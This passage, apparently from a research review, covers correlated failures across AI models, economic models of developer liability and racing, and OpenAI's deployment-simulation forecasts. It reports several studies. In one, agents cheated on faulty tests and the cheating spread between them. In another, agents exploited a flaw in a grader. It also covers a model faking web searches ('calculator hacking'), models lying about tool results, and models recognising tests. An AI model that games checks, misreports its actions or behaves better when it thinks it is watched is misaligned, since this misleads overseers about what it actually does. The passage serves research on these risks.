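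Models' errors overlap less on some tasks. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of Buddhist texts from Pali. In 132 of the 150 passages where reviewers found a major error, they found one in only one model's translation. The overlap may be somewhat larger, because the reviewers judged fewer than half of the translations of those passages, concentrating on the ones that looked most unusual.

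Pairwise comparisons can also miss the worst case, in which every model fails at once. If three models are each wrong on half of all questions, with no correlation between any two, the share of questions that all three get wrong can still be anything from zero to a quarter. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this share for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. An error in the answer key would count as a failure by every model, so some of the 17 may not be real failures. The models never all failed on the same science question in a multiple-choice test, but when Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, every model failed on 10 of them.

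The variance formula has the same weakness, because two services with equal N, p and ρ have the same standard deviation but can have very different chances of a catastrophic day.

Many requests have no single right answer, and the concern with these is that millions of people will get much the same ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. On a scale of similarity in meaning, answers from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But the random pairs mostly answered different requests, so they would have been less alike anyway. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Some similarity remained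 after they allowed for this, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

When AI models make the same errors, their users come to share those errors only if they adopt the models' answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation arises because an unexpected event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Spiro then examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected given that they also moved towards the true outcomes. However, the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and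 skilled forecasters are probably among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.

### Failures that spread between agents

The errors described so far coincide because the models are alike, but when agents work together, one failure can also cause the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, whose design and analysis were preregistered. They involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could submit honest code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to satisfy the test.

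Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheats, which still showed how to pass the test, cheated too.

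Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed each agent the unlabelled submissions of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the first problem, where honest agents stayed silent, the cheating rate rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task. The difference between 44 and 2 percent is weaker evidence of cause than the team experiments, which varied what otherwise identical agents saw.

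The results differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Nearly all the experiments on how to stop the spread used gpt-5.6-luna, and every task had a test that only a cheat could pass, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. However, they show that a failure rate measured on single agents can greatly underestimate the rate in a team.

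Google DeepMind saw something similar without planting a cheat, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In about an hour, 100 of the company's agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematics problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

Honest warnings reduced the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiments. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without them. But warnings worked poorly once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents then still cheated after being warned. Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes an experiment to see whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop agents from copying them.

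### Reducing the correlation or its consequences

One proposal, called gradual updates, is to apply staged release to models already in use. If an update harms one user in 100 and the developer notices when only 1 percent of a million people have it, 100 people are harmed instead of 10,000. This does not help with harms that take longer to appear than the developer waits between stages, or with flaws that every version already contains.

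If developers offered a choice of versions, some users could stay on an older model while others moved to the new one. OpenAI already offers this to programmers, and Vaid used it to keep the models fixed during the experiments. Staying on an older model protects users from new faults but leaves them with old ones that the update fixed. Versions of one model also tend to share mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time.

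Researchers have tested combinations of suppliers, with modest results. One approach is to put the same question to several models and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and calculated how many independent judges would be worth as much:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The denominator is the bracket from the variance formula, with k judges in place of N users. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more similar judges can't raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. When models differ in quality, voting can be less accurate than the best one alone. In the Colombian law test, 15 models voting together scored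 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5. Chen found that a mixed group of about equally good models beat repeated answers from the best model, but only by about 2.7 percentage points.

A second approach is to have one company's model check another's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch, because copies of one model can fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much this helps in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, and inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both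 accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

How often two models make the same error depends on their accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors (ρ). If two models each accept 10 percent of false statements, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 7 percent lowers that share to 2.8 percent. When two candidate models are equally accurate, it is still worth choosing the one from a different family.

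Dividing users among several suppliers also limits a faulty update to one company's customers. In the example of a million users and a ρ of 0.01, four equal suppliers whose failures were unrelated would halve the standard deviation, from 1,000 to 500. If users of different suppliers had a correlation of 0.005, the standard deviation would fall only to about 790. The average would stay at 100 as long as all four models were equally safe. A second supplier is most clearly useful when the first withdraws its model or has an outage, because the replacement then only has to be available.

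One proposal is to limit how much critical services depend on AI models, which would reduce the damage from correlated failures rather than the correlation itself. A regulator could require hospitals to be able to work for a day without a model, or cap the share of a country's loan decisions that rely on any one model. Such rules cost money even when no model fails, and a cap requires companies to disclose which model their products use, because two competing products may send their requests to the same one. Some evidence supports changing the environment a model operates in as well as the model itself. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that language models acting for shippers in a simulated freight market converged on the same choices from the first day. Whether they continued to agree depended on the market's institutions, in which prices, capacities and ratings responded to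 what the models did.

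## Economic models of how capital and liability affect a developer's care

A developer pays for its own precautions, but other people bear much of the harm that those precautions would prevent. Economists call such a harm an externality. If another week of testing costs a company $10 million and saves its users $30 million in losses, the testing is worth doing. A company that looks only at profit will skip it unless it expects to lose more than $10 million in business, fines or damages as a result. Liability law can make the company pay for its users' losses, but only up to what the company can pay.

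### The judgment-proof problem

A judgment-proof company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company takes too little care, because losing everything it owns is the worst that a court can do to it. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one. A company that is neutral about risk therefore chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize:

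x + q(x) × min(A, H)

Here q(x) is the probability of an accident, A is the company's assets, H is the harm, and min(A, H) is the smaller of the two.

In an invented example, an accident would cause $100 billion of harm. Its probability is 10 percent without any care, and each $100 million spent on care removes about 63 percent of whatever risk remains. In symbols, q(x) = 0.1 × e^(−x/k), with k = $100 million. The company keeps spending until another dollar of care saves only a dollar of expected liability. Setting the derivative to zero gives q = k / min(A, H), and from that:

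x = k × ln(min(A, H) / $1 billion)

| Company's assets | Spending on care | Remaining probability of an accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | none | 10% | $10 billion |
| $5 billion | $161 million | 2% | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $300 million | 0.5% | $500 million |
| $100 billion or more | $461 million | 0.1% | $100 million |

The company with $5 billion could prevent $1.9 billion of expected harm by spending another $300 million on care, but that would reduce its own expected liability by only $95 million. It may also release a model that it should have kept back. The release costs society about $2.2 billion, but the company bears only $261 million of that in care and expected damages, so it will release the model if it earns more than $261 million.

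Shavell treated care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) identifies this assumption as important for comparing liability rules. Victims cannot claim money that a company has already spent on care. In this example, the correction for that spending is tiny, because care uses only about 3 percent of the smaller company's assets.

Capital can raise care, but only if the company expects courts to make it pay. If victims have a 5 percent chance of winning, a company with $100 billion expects to pay $5 billion after an accident, so it takes no more care than a company with $5 billion that is certain to lose. Money from a secured loan may also add little to what victims can collect, because the lender can usually claim the collateral before they do.

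Correlated failures make the problem worse. Suppose a model causes $1 billion of expected harm a year. If the harm comes as a steady flow of small claims, a company with $5 billion can pay them all. If it comes as a 1 percent annual chance of a $100 billion accident, the company expects to pay only 1 percent of its $5 billion, or $50 million a year, which is one-twentieth of the expected harm.

### The cost of waiting

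Some precautions take time as well as money. Suppose a month of testing would cut the probability of the $100 billion accident from 2 to 1 percent. A company that can and expects to pay in full would save $1 billion in expected liability. The testing is worth it to that company if the delay costs $0.5 billion in profit, but not if it costs $5 billion. A company with $5 billion in assets would save only $50 million from the same testing.

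New capital raises the amount a company stands to lose in an accident, but only until its assets equal the harm. It can keep raising the cost of delay beyond that point, for example if the company has spent the money on data centres that earn little until the next model is released. If the company uses the money to gain more users, the harm from a given flaw also grows.

The cost of delay also depends on rivals, because part of the $5 billion may be sales that a competitor would make instead. Those sales are a loss to the company but mostly not to society, so the company can have a financial reason to rush even when the public would lose very little from a delay.

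### Racing against rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

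The teams settle at an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is:

1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

More rivals and more enmity raise this risk. A larger μ lowers it, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. The other two columns below come from the paper's formulas for teams that know their own capability and teams that know every team's capability. All the figures assume μ = 2.

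| Teams and enmity | No knowledge | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises risk here because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to compete, and a leader that knows a rival is close cannot be very cautious if it wants to win. However, more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. The idea that weak teams take more risks fits the results of an experiment with human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly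 chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a fixed amount of resources to divide between speed and safety, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no budgets. In this model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk. Giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. It also lowers the risk when there are few firms, because they put enough of the extra resources into safety, but raises it when the number of firms is above a critical level.

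At that critical number, the expected value of reaching the goal also turns negative, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for two players, such as the United States and China, who deploy early despite a negative expected value.

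Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated two reasons for racing. Each lab ignores the part of the catastrophe risk that falls on its rivals, and each wants to win a commercial prize by arriving early. In the model, N labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time, and a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least:

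Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The monthly discount rate r is 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and the prize is a share π = 0.5 of the industry's value. With three labs, the threshold is about 8.3 percent, of which the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points. If the same rule applies to all labs, the threshold is 0.25 percent because no lab can gain a lead.

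In Gan's main example, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6 percent. These figures do not predict how dangerous AI is, because the 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a published scenario, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If racing instead carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 4 percent. With the main example's other settings unchanged, racing carries a 53 percent probability of catastrophe for two labs and 81 percent for four.

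### When rivals slow down by themselves

A shared danger can also lead rivals to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 while safety research advances at a steady speed g. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes the risk of racing:

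- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace
- between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria
- above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed whatever the rival does is no longer an equilibrium

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A low hazard makes racing unavoidable, because each firm then gains more from growth than it expects to lose. The total risk may still be large, since a small hazard adds up for as long as the race continues. Faster safety research and more patient firms make a safe pace easier to sustain.

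Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. If a firm can hide its progress for a period L, it can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival responds. For intermediate hazards, firms can sustain a safe pace only if L is short enough. The models differ in what firms can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and make a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and retaliate. Publishing test scores may therefore intensify a race in which nobody has agreed to slow down, while inspections can support restraint once firms want it.

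Inspections do not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop for good but suspect that their rival may never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Much faster detection removes this problem.

### What the models leave out

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals hold back because a disaster would ruin them too. Most harms described earlier, such as bad medical advice or fake nude pictures, would leave the developer in business. Its rivals' customers might never hear of these harms, so the industry has much less to gain from joint restraint. The models are about a single catastrophe, and a developer that prevents it could still cause thousands of smaller harms a day.

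The company in Shavell's model knows how much each precaution lowers the risk, which no AI developer knows for rare failures. The company also cares only about money, whereas real developers employ people who may refuse to release a dangerous model, and some are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. A developer that expects an accident to drive away its customers has a reason to take care even if no court would hold it liable.

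Gan's model fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety and leaves out revenue from customers and the benefits customers get from better AI. *Strategic Preemption* acknowledges that it treats the speed of safety learning as given and as equal for both sides. None of these race models includes investors who decide which developer to fund. If investors favour the fastest one, capital becomes a result of the race as well as a cause.

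### Liability and punitive damages

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. With strict liability, courts don't have to decide how much testing is enough, and the developer has to count all the harm when deciding whether to release a model. But Shavell found that negligence works better for some companies that could not pay for all the harm they cause. If the law in the example requires $461 million of care, any company with more than about $37 billion will spend that amount to avoid liability. Under strict liability, a company with $37 billion would spend only $361 million.

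The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for frontier AI, and in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* he compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. Writers disagree about how far liability can replace regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem". Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. The judgment-proof problem supports their view for the largest harms. So does Weil's concession, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that courts cannot sensibly hold a lab liable for making its rivals hurry.

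Some harms could be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes addressing them through punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make the amount developers expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a model has a 0.01 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, or $1 billion of expected harm, and a 20 percent chance of causing a related $100 million accident. If the accident happened, a court would add $5 billion to the damages, because a 20 percent chance of paying $5 billion is an expected payment of $1 billion.

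This gives a developer a reason to prevent a catastrophe before one happens, which ordinary damages cannot do. But if the smaller accident had only a 1 percent chance of happening, the award would have to be $100 billion, and most companies would be judgment-proof again. Some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

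Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to damages awards without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would therefore set higher awards where preventing such accidents also reduces the risk of catastrophe. That principle is right, but to apply it, courts would need to know how closely the two risks are linked.

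### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure itself, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore concludes that the law must require insurance, and cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that judgment-proof companies take less care. Weil proposes, among other things, compulsory insurance coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

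Shavell showed that the effect depends on what insurers can observe. If they can see how much care a company takes and price it correctly, the company with $5 billion in the example spends $461 million on care and pays a premium of $100 million for full cover. If they cannot, care no longer lowers the premium, and the company has no financial reason to take any. The probability of an accident returns to 10 percent, and a fair premium would be $10 billion, twice what the company owns, so insurance might shut the company down rather than make it careful. Insurers would also need enough capital to pay $100 billion at once, or they would be judgment-proof themselves.

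The law could instead require a minimum level of assets, which *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares with insurance. The company then has its own money at stake, so its incentive to take care does not depend on what an insurer can see. But a $100 billion minimum would exclude companies that could easily afford the $100 million of expected harm. Having fewer competitors reduces risk in most models of AI races, but it also leaves more people dependent on the same AI system.

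Legislators could also extend liability to a parent company or shareholders. In his 1986 paper, Shavell argued that this reduces risk to the extent that these owners have assets of their own and can control the company. It would make investors more careful about what they fund, but it could reduce the capital available for safety work.

### Taxes and profit sharing

A government could tax a developer on its expected harm, q(x) × H, and collect the tax before any accident, so that later bankruptcy would not weaken the incentive to take care. In the example, a correct tax leads even the company with $5 billion to spend $461 million on care and pay $100 million in tax. But q is hard to measure, and forecasts of rare failures can easily be wrong by a factor of 50. If the government's estimate were always 50 times too low, the company would spend only $69 million on care and leave a 5 percent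 chance of an accident. A flat tax per message would be easier to collect, but it would discourage use without rewarding care.

Even an accurate tax does not remove the reward for being first. In Gan's example, a tax that makes each lab count the full loss its research could impose on all three labs cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. A tax that also covered harm to the public would lower the probability further.

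Another proposal is to reduce the prize through a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* argues that this makes losing the race less costly. The effect could be large. By Gan's figures, lowering the prize's share of industry value from 50 to 25 percent cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. But the promise has to be binding, because the winner will have a strong incentive to break it.

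### Agreements to slow down

Rivals lose no ground to each other if they all slow down together, but one lab slowing down alone achieves much less. In Gan's model of three labs, when one slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm, if it can convince its rivals that it will keep its commitment. They also find that a public project that puts safety before speed could make private firms more cautious.

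An agreement that covers safety work but not the pace of development may achieve less than it seems to. Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits but does not limit that pace. In the model, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

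Gan also finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, so labs would slow to the agreed pace without a rule on speed. Any delay would give the publishing lab a head start. Publication would also let foreign rivals read the findings.

The main objection to an agreement is that each member gains by breaking it secretly, so it needs inspections that find violations quickly. Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that meet to agree on the pace of research could also agree on prices. Gan argues for treating the two kinds of agreement differently but does not claim that an exemption for research would be harmless. Delay also deprives the public of any good that better models would have done in the meantime, and neither Gan nor Fudenberg and Koh include that loss in their calculations.

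## Simulating a release with past conversations

A developer that wants to weigh the harm of a release against its benefits, or a government that wants to tax that harm, needs to know how often the model will misbehave once people use it. A small test can provide an estimate only if its prompts resemble what people will really ask. The developer of a popular model has millions of examples of real requests in its records of conversations with the previous model.

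In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation, which uses past conversations to forecast problems after a model's release. The new model responds to old conversations, and the researchers count what goes wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's own releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compared the forecasts with what happened.

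### How the simulation works

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions that another AI model will use to grade replies, and measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
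5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a lease. The simulation keeps the questions and the first two answers but replaces the third answer with a new one from GPT-5.4. Nobody has to invent test questions or guess which topics will cause trouble, and a larger sample mostly requires more computing power.

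Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply per conversation, because regenerating several did not noticeably improve their estimates in early trials. The earlier replies still come from the old model, so the simulation could miss harm that a new model causes gradually over a long exchange. This matters more for agents that work for hours, and OpenAI recommends tests that match the length of real tasks.

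### The design of the trial

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying information. The conversations came from four releases: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Four releases allowed three forecasts, since each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model.

They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine were kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out conversations with attached files, ChatGPT's enterprise customers and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, so the results may not hold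 for those.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April 2026. The model was already in use by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test with difficult prompts, which consists of real conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

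### How the forecasts compared with real use

A developer about to release a model mostly wants to know which problems will get worse. Across the three forecasts, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), while the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 (54 percent). When misaligned behaviour is included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the large changes.

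The gap between 92 and 54 percent is less impressive than it looks. Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts missed were in extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one gave a bad answer, so the test showed no difference. The simulation got all three right, but its forecast rates suggest that the differences it predicted were only about one case in 200,000 replies each. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 out of 10 changes right and the difficult prompts got 7. Developers also learn only afterwards which changes were large, and across all 27 changes in disallowed content, the simulation got 20 right and the difficult prompts 16.

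The assumption of no change was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues had preregistered a score that measures how surprising the real counts would be if a forecast were correct:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate for a category, N is the number of real replies checked, and K is the number that showed the behaviour. A lower score is better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test gave no evidence that the simulation was better. The table shows eight of the categories, with all rates per 100,000 replies.

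| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's rate (forecast if nothing changes) | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
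| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, so assuming that rates would stay the same was a good guess. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The average score also depends mostly on a few common behaviours. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts and best on lying about tools, and it would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded. One release and 20 categories are too few to settle which method is better.

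The result against the difficult prompts also depends on which set of forecasts is used. The revised set initially beat them clearly (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not count the result as confirmation. The first set, the only one finished before release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

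The simulation's estimates were still fairly close in most categories. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. That is much smaller than the typical error when researchers extrapolate from a small test to the worst query, but counting fairly common behaviours is easier. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two and, more worryingly, all five were too low.

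### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A user who believes the chatbot has looked something up may trust the answer too much. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. According to an OpenAI passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug caused it by rewarding superficial use of the web tool, and calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

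Simulation could have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. When the researchers replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, an automated audit found the behaviour, even though the original conversations did not contain it. Old conversations can therefore reveal new faults in a new model. However, this was one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

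For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In a billion replies, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. The simulation also predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not, and the mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without that mismatch, the biggest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since corrected.

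Changes in what people asked had a smaller effect. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did from one model to the next. The researchers now think replaying only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had already affected the results of some alignment tests. It can also grow during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, about joint research by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes a rise from 2 to 20.6 percent between an early and a late version of one model.

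A good test result can be almost uninformative if the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes tests by Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. In 50.6 percent of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

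Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
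|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |

The model identified ordinary maths and programming tests almost as reliably, with rates of 98.9 to 100 percent. It seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

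These results show a large advantage over tests that people write for the purpose, but not necessarily over OpenAI's difficult prompts, which also come from real conversations and which the researchers left out of this comparison.

### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is fairly safe when the model only writes text. But an agent also edits files, runs programs and contacts other computers, so an unreleased model with access to the real systems could do the damage that researchers are trying to predict.

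Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and replayed the last part of each with a new model. Whenever the new model used a tool, GPT-5.4 wrote the response. To make the responses realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 a record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 could also run some commands in the copied code and report the true result.

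A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated versions of each session and had to pick out the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulation had all of it. Guessing would produce an error rate of 50 percent. Newer models may be better at telling the two apart. OpenAI reported that when GPT-5.6 Sol later judged a simulation of its own release, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 42 percent of the time.

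### Public conversations for outside auditors

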